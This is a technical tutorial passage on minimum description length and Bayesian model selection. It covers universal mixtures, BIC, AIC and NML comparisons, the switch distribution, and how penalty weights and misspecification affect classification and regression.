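The theorem does not guarantee that the method selects the true source. Suppose the source produces only 0s and has a codeword of 3 bits. A rival with weight 7/8 assigns probability 2^(−t) to a 1 at the t-th digit. On a sequence of 0s, the rival's total never reaches 2 bits, while the source's stays at 3, so the method always selects the rival. But the rival's forecasts soon become almost identical to the source's. In other cases, the method can switch between two hypotheses forever while their forecasts become indistinguishable.

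The theorem also gives no rate. Suppose the list contains "1s forever" and "n ones, then 0s forever", and the second is true but has the longer codeword. The method then keeps predicting "1s forever" until the first 0 arrives, which can take arbitrarily long because n can be any number. The mixture cannot rule out the wrong sequence before then either, but it always gives the switch some probability.

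All these guarantees assume that the list of hypotheses contains the source. Hutter calls it an exaggeration to claim that MDL, unlike Bayesian methods, works without this assumption. The source must at least be close to some hypothesis, and similar results then exist for both MDL and Bayesian methods.

### The shortest program and the sum over programs

The assumption that the list contains the true source is weakest when the list contains every computable source. This is Solomonoff's setting, in which a source has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program on a fixed universal machine. The list then contains the true source if any program, with or without random numbers, could have generated the data. Some programs stop producing output, so the list also includes distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1, but the bounds still hold. For a source with a 100-bit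 program, the mixture's total squared error is at most 69, while the corresponding bound for two-part MDL is of order 10^30.

Up to a constant factor, Solomonoff's mixture gives the data x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

summing over all programs p whose output begins with x, without counting extensions of a program that already qualifies. This is the probability that the machine's output begins with x if fair coin tosses supply the program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from this random program and shows that it amounts to drawing a source at random and then drawing data from that source. The weight of a source is then the total probability of all its descriptions, so a source with many long descriptions can outweigh one with a single shorter description. The drawback is that these weights, unlike those based on shortest programs,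 can change by more than a constant factor if one switches to another universal machine.

Selection keeps only the largest term of the sum, which belongs to the shortest program whose output begins with x. Poland and Hutter show that this program's length equals the two-part code length over computable sources, up to a constant. A fixed decoding routine can combine a program for the source and a codeword for the data into one program that prints the data. Conversely, a program that prints the data is itself a hypothesis that predicts one sequence with certainty.

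The shortest program is at least −log₂ M(x) bits long, and Péter Gács proved in 1983 that the difference can be arbitrarily large. The gap disappears if the list of hypotheses also includes distributions whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because the mixture is then, in effect, one of the hypotheses. But selecting the mixture does not identify which particular source produced the data.

The machine partly determines whether universal selection predicts as badly as the bound allows. Poland and Hutter construct a machine that assigns N-bit programs to the troublesome coins, and the total error for a fair coin is then at least proportional to 2^N. They could not rule out the same behaviour on more natural machines, partly because it is unclear how to define "natural". For computable sequences without randomness, Hutter obtained a better bound, the cube of the shortest program's length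 times a constant that may be huge.

### What selection offers

Neither the universal mixture nor the shortest program is computable, but on practical lists of hypotheses, selection usually takes less computation. A mixture needs the forecasts of every hypothesis with appreciable weight at every step, and even a good approximation can require a lot of computation. Static MDL needs only one hypothesis at a time. Dynamic MDL lacks this advantage because it repeats the search for every possible next item. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* describes its computational demands as close to those of the full mixture. Static MDL is therefore the usual choice. Poland and Hutter add that many common prediction methods fit a hypothesis with a penalty for complexity and then predict with it, which amounts to static MDL or an approximation to it. Some penalties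 rest on a different theory and do not fit this description.

A selected hypothesis also gives readers a claim, such as "the coin has a bias of 0.727", that they can check against other evidence or use in a further calculation. A mixture of ten coins forecasts the next toss without singling out one bias. However, a selected hypothesis can mislead if many others fit nearly as well. After 500 ones in the example with 1,024 sequences, static MDL selects one of 524 hypotheses with equal description lengths, and the selected hypothesis does not indicate that the other 523 exist.

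The difference between the two code lengths gives the selected hypothesis's share of the mixture's current weight. If the two-part code is g bits longer than the mixture code, this share is R(x)/P_mix(x) = 2^(−g), and the two forecasters' probabilities for any future event differ by at most 1 − 2^(−g). For the ten biases spaced by standard error and 70 heads in 100 tosses, g is 0.07 bits. The selected coin then has about 95% of the weight, so replacing the mixture with this coin changes no probability by more than about 0.05. With 50 heads, g is 1 bit, so the selected coin has only about half of the weight. In the list of sequences, g is still 9 bits after 500 ones, so the selected hypothesis has only about 0.2% of the weight.

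## Choose between model classes

Once each class has a single code, choosing between classes is much like choosing one hypothesis from a list. For example, we may want to decide whether a coin is fair or has some unknown bias, or which degree of polynomial suits a set of points. The procedure has four steps.

1. Represent each class k by a universal code, such as an NML or mixture code, with length L_k(x) on the data x.
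2. Give each class's index, its number on the list, a code length L(k), subject to the Kraft inequality.
3. For each class, add L(k) and L_k(x).
4. Choose the class with the smallest sum.

Barron and colleagues state the rule in this form. If there are only a few classes, one can give every index the same code length, which then doesn't affect the choice. For an infinite list, such as polynomials of every degree, one can use Rissanen's code for whole numbers. Plug-in codes are risky in step 1 because their regret depends on the variance of the data when the model class is misspecified.

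Relative to the class it selects, the whole scheme has a regret of

L(k) + (regret of the code for class k).

To encode the data, we choose the class that gives the shortest total description, then send its index followed by the data encoded with that class's code. The regret relative to any class on the list is at most the length of that class's index plus the regret of its code. Knowing in advance which class to use would save only the bits that encode the index.

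Instead of choosing one class, one can average over all of them with weights 2^(−L(k)). As with single hypotheses, averaging never takes more bits than choosing. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011) also gives a lower limit. If k is the class whose own code is shortest on the data x, averaging takes between L_k(x) and L_k(x) + L(k) bits, so it saves at most the L(k) bits needed to encode k.

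### A fair coin or an unknown bias

The fair coin is a class with one member, so its code has no regret and always takes 100 bits for 100 tosses. The class of coins with any bias fits at least as well, but its NML code has a regret of 3.72 bits.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Best coin in hindsight | NML code for the class | Fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 99.28 | 103.00 | 100 |
| 61 | 96.48 | 100.20 | 100 |
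| 62 | 95.80 | 99.52 | 100 |
| 70 | 88.13 | 91.85 | 100 |

With 70 heads, the class has the shorter code by about 8 bits. With 55 heads, the best coin saves only 0.7 bits, which is less than the regret, so the rule selects the fair coin. More tosses can reverse that choice. If the same proportion continues to 550 heads in 1,000 tosses, the saving grows to 7.2 bits but the regret grows only to about 5.3, so the class has the shorter code.

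If each index takes 1 bit, choosing takes 101 bits for the sequence with 55 heads and averaging takes 100.8.

### Which variables to include

Regression predicts a quantity from some of the available variables, and every subset of the variables defines a class. With 20 candidates, the code that Grünwald and Roos recommend takes about 14.5 bits to name a subset of three. Naming the empty subset takes only the log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits needed to state how many variables the subset contains. The description of a three-variable class is therefore 10.2 bits longer than that of the class with no variables, before any data are encoded.

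The coefficients of the three variables also lengthen the code. If the variables are uncorrelated and on a common scale, a suitable one-part code takes about ½ log₂ n bits per coefficient, or 10 bits for three coefficients and 100 observations. In total, the better fit has to save about 20 bits. With normally distributed noise of known variance σ², reducing the sum of squared errors by D shortens the code by D/(2σ² ln 2) bits, so the three variables must reduce the sum by about 28σ². Noise alone contributes about 100σ² to the sum.

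The index bits offset the better fit that searching produces by chance. Three useless variables chosen in advance would reduce the residual sum of squares by 3σ² on average, because they fit some of the noise. But someone who tries all 20 variables and keeps the three that fit best can expect a reduction of about 10σ², even if all 20 are useless. A criterion that counts only the chosen variables' coefficients doesn't account for the 17 that the search discarded.

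Finding the best subset is a separate difficulty, because twenty variables have about a million subsets and each further variable doubles the number. Grünwald and Roos count variable selection among the most computationally demanding MDL procedures, and the computation required is one reason shortcuts such as the Lasso are popular.

### BIC and AIC

Two older criteria start from the hindsight length of a class with k parameters and add a penalty that depends on the class only through k. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 1.44k bits, or one nat per parameter, regardless of the amount of data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, adds (k/2) log₂ n bits.

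BIC's penalty is the term in the expansion of the NML regret that grows with n. BIC omits the terms that do not depend on n, including the one that measures how many distinguishable hypotheses the class contains. These terms rarely matter in large samples, but they can reverse a choice in small ones. For 100 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the penalty is 3.32 bits under BIC and 3.72 under NML. With 61 heads, the total for the unknown-bias class is 99.80 bits under BIC and 100.20 under NML. The fair-coin model takes 100 bits, so BIC selects the unknown-bias class and NML selects the fair coin.

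BIC can also overestimate the regret. Suppose the alternative to the fair coin is the class of coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6. This class still has one parameter, so the BIC penalty is 3.32 bits, but the exact NML regret is only 1.38 bits. With 59 heads, the total for the class is 100.97 bits under BIC and 99.03 under NML, so the class has a shorter code length than the fair coin under NML but not under BIC.

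AIC is further from MDL than BIC is. If AIC's totals for 100 tosses were code lengths, their Kraft sum would be 13.21/e ≈ 4.9. The limit is 1, so no prefix code has these lengths, and the excess grows with the number of tosses. BIC's sum is 1.32, which is also too large but stays bounded. In the regression with 20 useless variables, AIC keeps any variable that reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 2σ². A useless variable has a 16% chance of doing this, so AIC keeps about three on average. With 100 observations, BIC keeps about 0.6. The MDL code with its index bits includes a useless variable in about 2% of data sets.

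Two model classes with the same number of parameters can have very different regrets. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. In Expected Utility, the parameters are an exponent and a baseline level of wealth. Both bend the curve that relates money to its value for the person, so their effects largely overlap. In Dual Theory, the person values money in proportion to its amount but distorts the probabilities, and the parameters separately control the curvature and the height of the distortion. This theory can fit many more patterns, and its NML regret is 7.4 bits, compared with 2.7 for Expected Utility.

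Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets from each theory. Each set contained noisy valuations of 50 gambles.

| Source of the data | AIC | BIC | Five-fold cross-validation | NML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected Utility | 48% | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Dual Theory | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

*Percentage of data sets for which each criterion chose the true source's theory.*

When models have the same number of parameters, AIC and BIC compare only their fit, and Dual Theory often fits noisy data generated by Expected Utility better than Expected Utility does. The regret also depends on the experiment's design. If the gambles differ little in their payoffs, bending the utility curve hardly changes the predictions, so theories that bend the curve have less regret.

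Cueva also reanalysed real choices between earlier and later payments. Standard criteria selected a flexible theory in which impatience can rise or fall over time, because it fitted marginally better, whereas NML selected hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience can only fall. The simulations are stronger evidence, since nobody knows which theory is right for the real choices.

### Bayes factors and cross-validation

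Bayesian model selection is equivalent to MDL if each class's code is a mixture and the prior probability of class k is 2^(−L(k)). The Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two classes give to the data, is then 2 to the power of the difference in code length. With Jeffreys' prior, 70 heads give a factor of about 300 in favour of an unknown bias, and 55 heads give a factor of about 7.6 in favour of the fair coin.

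BIC approximates this method. By the formula for a mixture's regret, the two agree in large samples if the prior density at the best fit is √(J/2π), where J is the Fisher information. This density is the peak of a normal prior with as much information as one observation. With other priors, the two differ by a constant in large samples.

When the simpler class is a single hypothesis, such as the fair coin, a mixture code also protects against selective stopping. Van Der Pas and Grünwald's *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* points out that if the coin is fair, the probability that the mixture code is ever c or more bits shorter than the fair-coin code is at most 2^(−c), however many tosses are made. The bound therefore holds even if an experimenter checks the result after every toss and chooses when to stop. AIC does not give this protection. If the simpler class has unknown parameters, standard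 codes generally lose the guarantee, though Grünwald and Roos describe a special code for the simpler class that restores it.

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each of 100 tosses with the frequency of heads among the other 99. The total loss is 100.05 bits with 57 heads and 99.61 with 58, compared with 100 for a fair coin, so the method selects an unknown bias from 58 heads on. AIC has the same threshold. Grünwald and Roos note that such agreement is typical, and that cross-validation with a fixed number of parts usually behaves similarly. Neither total is a code length, because the predictions use later tosses, which a receiver decoding in order does not yet have.

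### Finding the smallest true class or predicting well

A selection method is consistent if, when one of the classes contains the source, the probability of selecting the smallest such class tends to 1 as the data grow. The table shows how often three criteria wrongly reject a fair coin.

| Criterion | Heads (or tails) needed in 100 tosses | Fair coin rejected, 100 tosses | Fair coin rejected, 10,000 tosses |
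| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIC | 58 | 13% | 16% |
| BIC | 61 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| NML | 62 | 2.1% | 0.2% |

AIC's error rate settles at about 16% because its penalty stays the same while chance keeps producing improvements in fit of the same size. BIC, Bayes factors and MDL with the usual codes are consistent under mild conditions. Consistency does not help when no class contains the source. In that case, standard MDL performs badly on some noisy classification problems, even with unlimited data.

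AIC has an advantage in prediction. Suppose the true bias is 0.515 and there are 10,000 tosses. BIC then chooses the fair coin about half of the time, and when it does, the squared error of the estimated bias is 0.015² = 0.000225. The observed frequency would have an average squared error of 0.000025, one ninth as large. With more tosses this bias becomes easy to detect, but the worst case moves to a bias closer to 0.5. The worst-case error of BIC is larger than the best possible by a factor that grows like log n. AIC avoids this factor because it accepts the larger class more readily.

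Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that this conflict, called the AIC–BIC dilemma, is unavoidable. In the regression problem he studied, every consistent method has a worst-case error that exceeds the optimal rate by a factor that grows without limit. Van der Pas and Grünwald explain why. To keep the worst-case error low, a method must rarely choose the small class when the source lies just outside it. But data from such a source look almost the same as data from the small class, so the method will also keep choosing the large class when the small one is true.

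### Large classes learn slowly

Van Erven and colleagues trace the poor predictions of Bayesian and MDL selection to the early part of the data. A large class has more parameters to learn, so it predicts worse than a small class at first. Its predictions may later become better, but the total code length still includes the early losses. The selection rule therefore does not choose the large class until its later gains have offset those losses.

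For a coin with bias 0.55, predicting the next toss with a bias estimated from n tosses adds about 1/(2n) nats to the expected loss, while the fair-coin model always adds 0.005 nats. The fair-coin model therefore predicts better for roughly the first 100 tosses and worse after that. At toss 100, the Jeffreys mixture's total code length is on average about 2.2 bits longer than the fair-coin model's, and it doesn't catch up until about toss 580. Between tosses 100 and 580, MDL tends to choose the fair-coin model even though it predicts worse.

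The delay can lengthen the code far more if the classes differ greatly in size. Van Erven and colleagues encoded the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* character by character with two classes of Markov chains. The probabilities depend on the previous character in the first class and on the previous two in the second. The book uses 84 different symbols, so the classes have 6,972 and 585,648 parameters. They used a mixture code with uniform weights for each class.

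After 26,000 characters, the code for the smaller class had used 7,200 fewer bits than the code for the larger class. From then on the larger class predicted better, but the two totals were not equal until about 58,000 characters. Averaging over the two classes did not help, because the weight of a class depends exponentially on its total code length. The average predicted much like the smaller class until the totals were almost equal, and so used about 7,200 bits more than switching classes at the right moment would have. In a 2008 version of the paper by van Erven and colleagues, the same experiment with *The Picture of Dorian Gray* put the smaller class 40,000 bits ahead after 100,000 characters, and the larger class needed another 210,000 characters to make up the difference. Both classes are crude descriptions of English, and van Erven and colleagues present the experiments only as illustrations.

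### Encoding a change of class

The remedy is a code that can change class partway through the data. For two classes, let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions that represent the small and the large one. The code predicts with P₀ before item t and with P₁ from item t on. The best t is unknown, so one averages over all of them with weights π(t):

P_switch(x) = Σ π(t) P₀(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) P₁(xₜ, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

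This is the switch distribution. Its P₁ learns from all the earlier items, including those that P₀ predicted. A switch at t = 1 means using the large class throughout, and a switch after the last item means using only the small one. With π(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), the code is at most about 2 log₂ t bits longer than the code that switches at the best moment t in hindsight. We choose between the classes by comparing P_switch with P₀.

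The version in the *Alice* experiment allowed any number of switches in either direction. Under its weights, a single switch at character 26,000 takes about 33 bits to describe and saves roughly 7,000 bits. In the experiment, the code changed to the larger class almost as soon as that class began to predict better. If switching doesn't help, the code is at most 1 bit longer than ordinary averaging, because half of its weight is on never switching.

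This code can be used even if the source is believed to stay the same while the data needed to estimate its parameters accumulates.

Van Erven and colleagues prove that selection with the switch distribution is consistent under conditions only slightly stricter than those for Bayes factors. They also prove that the worst-case total excess prediction loss of one version of the switch distribution grows no faster than that of any selection criterion, including AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation. This result holds for independent data when no class contains the source but larger classes approximate it ever more closely. That version takes about n times as long to compute as the basic one. A faster version matches the best possible growth up to a constant factor, under stronger conditions.

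These results do not contradict Yang's theorem, because they sum the losses over all sample sizes, while the theorem concerns the error at each sample size separately. Van Der Pas and Grünwald prove that the switch distribution is close to optimal even by this stricter measure. For two nested exponential families, its worst-case error exceeds the optimal rate by a factor of at most order log log n. At 10,000 observations, ln n is 9.2 and ln ln n is 2.2, although the theorem does not specify the constants.

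The Hannan–Quinn criterion, a simpler rule whose penalty is a multiple of log log n, achieves the same rate. It is also consistent if the multiple is suitable. But it protects against selective stopping only in the limit of large samples. If the simpler class is a single hypothesis, the switch distribution, like a Bayes factor, provides this protection at every sample size.

Van Erven and colleagues also tested the method on simulated regression data. In one experiment, they drew 1,000 points from a cubic curve with noise, used each criterion to choose a polynomial of degree 0 to 6, and repeated this 200 times. AIC had the smallest total excess loss, although it often selected too high a degree even with all 1,000 points. The basic and fast switch distributions came next, and BIC and Bayesian averaging came last. The consistent methods all eventually selected degree 3, but BIC and Bayesian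 averaging needed more data to do so. The total excess loss was only about 20 bits.

In another experiment, the true curve was a step function, which no polynomial matches exactly, and the criteria could select degrees up to 35. From about 300 points on, AIC and the switch distributions selected similar degrees, while BIC and Bayes selected much lower ones and lost more bits than in the cubic case.

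The theorems about prediction apply only when the number of classes grows at most polynomially with the amount of data. They cover polynomials of increasing degree and histograms with increasing numbers of bins, but not general variable selection, where the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables.

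## Decide how heavily to weigh the hypothesis's length

In a two-part code, each bit of the hypothesis's codeword adds one bit to the total. Many related methods use a different rate and choose the hypothesis that minimizes

λ L(H) − log₂ P_H(x),

where the penalty weight λ is a positive number. With λ = 2, a hypothesis whose codeword is 10 bits longer has to save more than 20 bits on the data. Dividing the whole expression by λ doesn't change the winner, so the rule is equivalent to leaving L(H) alone and raising every probability P_H(x) to the power 1/λ. Bayesian statisticians call this power the learning rate.

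At λ = 1 the objective is the length of an actual message. Whether that weight is enough depends on how well one can minimize the objective, whether the class contains the source, and what counts as an error.

### Imperfect minimization when the list contains the source

The error bounds for prediction with a selected hypothesis assume an exact minimum, which a practical search may not find. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) study forecasters that use a hypothesis close to the minimum. The list of hypotheses is countable and contains the true source S, which has weight w = 2^(−L(S)). The measure is again the total expected squared error.

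Suppose first that the selected hypothesis may score up to C bits above the minimum. For every λ ≥ 1, the total error is then at most

336 λ 2^(C/λ) / w,

which is finite, so the forecasts still converge to the true probabilities. To see why, consider a rival Q with weight w_Q. The forecaster can select it only while the ratio Q(x)/S(x) is at least 2^(−C) (w/w_Q)^λ. If S generates the data, this ratio has an expected value of at most 1, so it rarely gets large. Li and colleagues show that the expected error Q causes while the ratio is above a threshold r is at most 42/r. With λ = 1, each rival therefore contributes at most 42 × 2^C w_Q/w. The weights of all the rivals add up to at most 1, so the total is at most 42 × 2^C/w. A refinement of this argument covers larger λ.

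A heavier penalty makes slack less harmful. C bits of slack multiply the bound by λ 2^(C/λ), so ten bits multiply it by 1,024 at λ = 1 but only by about 19 at λ = 7. The bound is also nearly tight in the worst case. In one construction, the source produces only 0s and the rival hypotheses take turns assigning equal probability to 0 and 1. Each such forecast halves the probability that the rival gives the data, but the slack lets the forecaster select the same rival several times.

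For λ below 1 the argument fails because the sum of w_Q^λ over the rivals can be infinite, and a hypothesis that memorizes the data can then win. Suppose the list contains all computable sources, with shortest programs as codewords, and a fair coin produces 1,000 tosses. One hypothesis on the list outputs those 1,000 tosses and then 0s forever. Ignoring fixed overheads, its codeword needs about 1,000 bits for the tosses and 20 for their number, and it then predicts the data with certainty. At λ = 1 it loses to the fair coin by about 20 bits, and this margin grows with log n until it exceeds any fixed slack. At λ = 0.5 it wins, because it scores about 510 bits while the fair coin still scores about 1,000.

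Another memorizing hypothesis could treat future tosses as fair and forecast well. But Li and colleagues prove that, for every λ below 1, there is always a hypothesis that fits all the past tosses, is certain about the next one, and scores within a fixed number of bits of the minimum. A forecaster allowed to use any hypothesis within that many bits of the minimum can choose such a hypothesis every time, so the squared error is ½ at every toss and the total is infinite.

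If the score may exceed the minimum by a percentage, say 1%, the slack grows with the data. Typical fair tosses take about one bit each under any code, so the slack is about n/100 bits for n tosses. A coin with bias 0.55 needs 1.0072 bits per toss on average, only 0.72% more than the fair coin. Once there are enough tosses to make the length of its codeword negligible, the forecaster can keep selecting it forever, with a squared error of 0.005 each time. A larger λ only delays this, so no λ makes a percentage tolerance safe.

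These counterexamples show that the criterion permits bad hypotheses. A particular search might never pick them, but a guarantee would then have to rely on how that search works.

### A classification problem that more data does not solve

Exact minimization can also fail when the class doesn't contain the source. The clearest cases come from classification, where each hypothesis is a classifier c, a rule that predicts a label, 0 or 1, from some features. We judge a classifier by its error rate on new examples.

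Given the features of n examples, a two-part code for the labels names a classifier and then states which examples it gets wrong. If there are k of these, the objective is

λ L(c) + log₂ (n choose k) ≈ λ L(c) + n h(k/n),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy. Stating k itself takes another log₂(n + 1) bits for every classifier, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rule considers only classifiers that are wrong on at most half of the examples. This code suits labels that equal the classifier's output except for random flips, with the same flip probability for every example. Real errors tend to cluster on difficult examples, so misspecification is common here.

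In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (2004), Grünwald and Langford construct a problem in which standard MDL, with λ = 1, never finds the best classifier. Each example has infinitely many binary features, and classifier j outputs feature j. Classifier 0, the best one, is wrong on a random 10% of examples. On the hard examples, say 40% of the total, every other classifier guesses at random, independently of the rest. On the easy examples they are all right, so each has an error rate of 20%.

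Among 1,000 examples, about 400 are hard. A given bad classifier guesses all of them correctly with probability 2^(−400), so one of the first 2^400 or so will probably have no errors. Naming it takes about 416 bits with Rissanen's code for whole numbers, and the labels then take none. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but encoding its 100 or so errors takes about 464 bits. MDL therefore usually picks the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 20% of new examples. With more data, that classifier makes errors, but a new lucky one appears further down the list, and its advantage in code length over the good classifier grows in proportion to the number of examples.

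The argument works as long as twice the bad classifier's error rate is less than the binary entropy h(e), where e is the best classifier's error rate. With e = 10%, the error can stay as high as 23%. The largest gap between the two error rates is 16 percentage points, at e = 20%. Giving the best classifier a shorter codeword doesn't help, because this saves only a fixed number of bits.

Full Bayesian prediction takes a weighted vote of all the classifiers, which could cancel out random guesses. Grünwald and Langford therefore make the bad classifiers wrong slightly more than half of the time on hard examples, so that voting doesn't remove the errors. They also prove that the vote's average error rate is at most about h(e), or 47% when e is 10%. This is because whenever the vote is wrong, the mixture has given the true label a probability of at most ½ and so has lost at least one bit, and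 its total loss is at most about n h(e) bits, plus lower-order terms.

### The worst case for each weight

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting Along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out how bad the limiting error can be for every fixed λ. For λ ≤ 1, the worst case over all sources and all codes for the classifiers is

1 − 2^(−h(e)/λ).

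(They write L* for e and H for h.)

The formula comes from comparing two lengths. Suppose the bad classifiers have error rate q and make their errors independently on all examples, not just on hard ones. Each fits n examples perfectly with probability (1 − q)^n, so a search must try about (1 − q)^(−n) of them to find one that fits by chance, and naming that lucky classifier takes about −n log₂(1 − q) bits. It beats the good classifier if λ times this length is less than n h(e), that is, if q is less than the value in the formula. No code allows a worse result, because there are at most 2^b codewords of b bits, and much shorter codewords would name too few classifiers for one with that error rate to fit by chance. Lucky fits need fewer bits here than with Grünwald and Langford's hard examples, so the limit at λ = 1 rises from 23% to 28%.

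For λ > 1, the most harmful classifier no longer fits perfectly. Zhu and Srebro's formula then simplifies to the q below ½ that solves

−(λ − 1) log₂[q^s + (1 − q)^s] = h(e), with s = λ/(λ − 1).

| λ | Worst-case limit, best error 1% | Worst-case limit, best error 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 20.1% | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 12.2% |
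| 10 | 1.3% | 11.0% |

With λ ≥ 1, the limit stays below 50% if the best classifier does better than chance. With a smaller λ, this holds only if h(e) is less than λ, and the worst case approaches 100% as λ goes to zero. The error can be largest relative to the best classifier's when that classifier is very good. At λ = 1, it can be 2.8 times the best classifier's error if that error is 10%, and 5.4 times if it is 1%.

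### Let the weight grow with the data

No fixed λ brings the limit down to e. Searching through 2^b classifiers finds one whose observed error rate is lower than its true one by luck, and for small b the difference is proportional to √(b/n). The labels then take fewer bits by an amount proportional to √(bn), while the longer name adds only λb. However large λ is, the saving exceeds the penalty when b is a small enough fraction of n. A bad classifier can gain at most on the order of n/λ bits this way, which offsets a true error rate that exceeds e by on the order of 1/λ. If e is 10%, the excess is about 0.1/λ for large λ, so it disappears only as λ grows without limit.

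The penalty also applies to the good classifier, c*, whose name now adds λ L(c*)/n bits per example. Zhu and Srebro bound the expected excess error by a constant times

1/λ + λ (L(c*) + log₂ n)/n + √((log n)³/n),

where the constant depends only on how close e is to ½. The first two terms are equal when λ = √(n/(L(c*) + log₂ n)). For a classifier with a 20-bit name and 10,000 examples, that is about 17. Any λ proportional to √n gives an excess error that shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The method is still consistent, in the sense that its error rate approaches that of the best classifier, as long as λ grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. (The paper's introduction prints this upper limit upside down.)

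If λ grows in proportion to n, the data may never affect which classifier is chosen. Suppose there are only two classifiers, a good one with weight 0.1 and one barely better than guessing with weight 0.9. Their code lengths differ by log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Labels take at most one bit each, so the good classifier can save at most n bits on the labels. With λ = n, its penalty is 3.17n bits larger, so the rule picks the bad classifier at every sample size. Zhu and Srebro leave open what happens when λ grows at a rate between n/log n and n.

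An older rule, the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimization, has a similar balance built in. It minimizes

k/n + √(L(c)/n),

the observed error rate plus a penalty derived from a bound on test error. In the example with 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores 0 + √0.416 ≈ 0.64. The good one, with a 3.3-bit name, scores about 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 and wins easily. Grünwald and Langford prove that a close relative of this rule is consistent for every code that gives each classifier a codeword.

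### How much the worst case matters

The limits are for the worst case over both codes and sources. Grünwald and Langford's argument needs a code that names classifier number j in little more than log₂ j bits, as Rissanen's does. If the name takes d log₂ j bits, their argument only reaches errors up to h(e)/(2d). With d = 3 and e = 10%, that is 7.8%, which is less than e, so the argument proves nothing. With d = 3 and e = 1%, it is 1.3%, which is still more than e.

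Particular codes can also do much better than the worst one. Zhu and Srebro cite a 2023 result by Naren Manoj and Srebro about the shortest program that reproduces all the labels, which corresponds to λ = 0. When e is 10%, that program's limiting error is at most 28%, the figure in the λ = 1 row, although the worst case over all codes at λ = 0 is 100%.

The problem also disappears if the set of classifiers is finite or otherwise limited enough that observed error rates converge to the true ones for all classifiers at once. The code for the hypotheses then has a negligible effect in large samples. The risk is with rich, infinite sets, where people most need a penalty on complexity.

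An earlier dispute raised the same doubt about codes. Michael Kearns and colleagues found in 1997 that two-part MDL did badly on a classification task. M. Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues replied that the problem was a code that ignored how precisely the hypotheses' parameters needed to be stated, and that MDL did well with a better code. Grünwald and Langford accept that sensible codes for realistic hypotheses may avoid their result. But they point out that, with unlimited data, almost any code is good enough if the noise model is correct, while the choice of code can still matter if the model is wrong.

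If the noise model is correct, meaning that the labels come from some classifier on the list and each is flipped with the same probability, standard MDL is consistent at λ = 1, but the amount of data it needs again depends on the source and the code. Zhu and Srebro show that, for any sample size, some combination of source and code gives an error that exceeds e by more than a fixed amount. They bound this error in large samples by 2e(1 − e), which is 18% when e is 10%.

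Even an ordinary source can violate the noise model. In a variant of Grünwald and Langford's example, classifier 0 is the best possible predictor of the label from the features. It is never wrong on easy examples and is wrong on a quarter of the hard ones. MDL still fails, even though the only false assumption is that all examples are equally noisy. One could give different groups of examples their own noise rates, as Bayesian methods for decision trees often do with the leaves, but this makes the class much larger.

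### Learn the weight from the data

The right λ depends on how wrong the class is, so one can try to estimate λ. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) do this for ordinary regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Half of their simulated points lie exactly at (0, 0). For the rest, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is normal noise around 0. The best prediction of y is therefore always 0, which even the smallest class contains. Larger classes add polynomial terms up to degree 50. Every class is wrong only in treating the noise variance as the same at every x.

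With 100 data points, the standard Bayesian mixture of these classes overfits badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the right curve. In related experiments, it gives most of its weight to ever larger classes as the data grow. The mixture does very well if the noise variance really is constant. Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the overfitting to what they call hypercompression. By combining hypotheses that predict y badly on their own, the mixture gets a shorter code length than the best single hypothesis in the class. This helps if the goal is a short code, but the squared error of the mixture's predictions is large.

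Their remedy, Safe Bayes, chooses the learning rate η = 1/λ as follows.

1. List some candidate values, starting at η = 1 and going down.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each item, weight every hypothesis by its prior weight times its probability for the earlier items raised to the power η.
3. Draw a hypothesis at random according to these weights, and record its average logarithmic loss on the next item over all possible draws.
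4. Choose the η with the smallest total.

Step 3 records the average loss of single draws, whereas a prequential code would record the loss of the averaged forecast. In these experiments, choosing η by the prequential loss gives a value close to 1 and doesn't fix the problem, because hypercompression lowers that loss. The average loss of single draws is never smaller than the loss of the averaged forecast, and it is much larger when the weight is spread over hypotheses that disagree. When the weight is concentrated, the two losses are nearly equal, so Safe Bayes tends to stay close to standard Bayes.

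In the polynomial example it chose η ≈ 0.4, or λ ≈ 2.5, and predicted well. Across the simulations it did far better than standard Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong and hardly worse when the assumption was right. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems. All the data were simulated, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to see whether the same happens with real data.

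In the worst classification problems, a constant such as 2.5 would not be enough because λ has to keep growing. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) analyses learning rates that depend on the data and may tend to zero or infinity as the sample grows. There are many ways to choose a learning rate, and *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) attributes the variety to different goals. A simple option is to hold out some data and pick the η that does best on them by the user's preferred measure.

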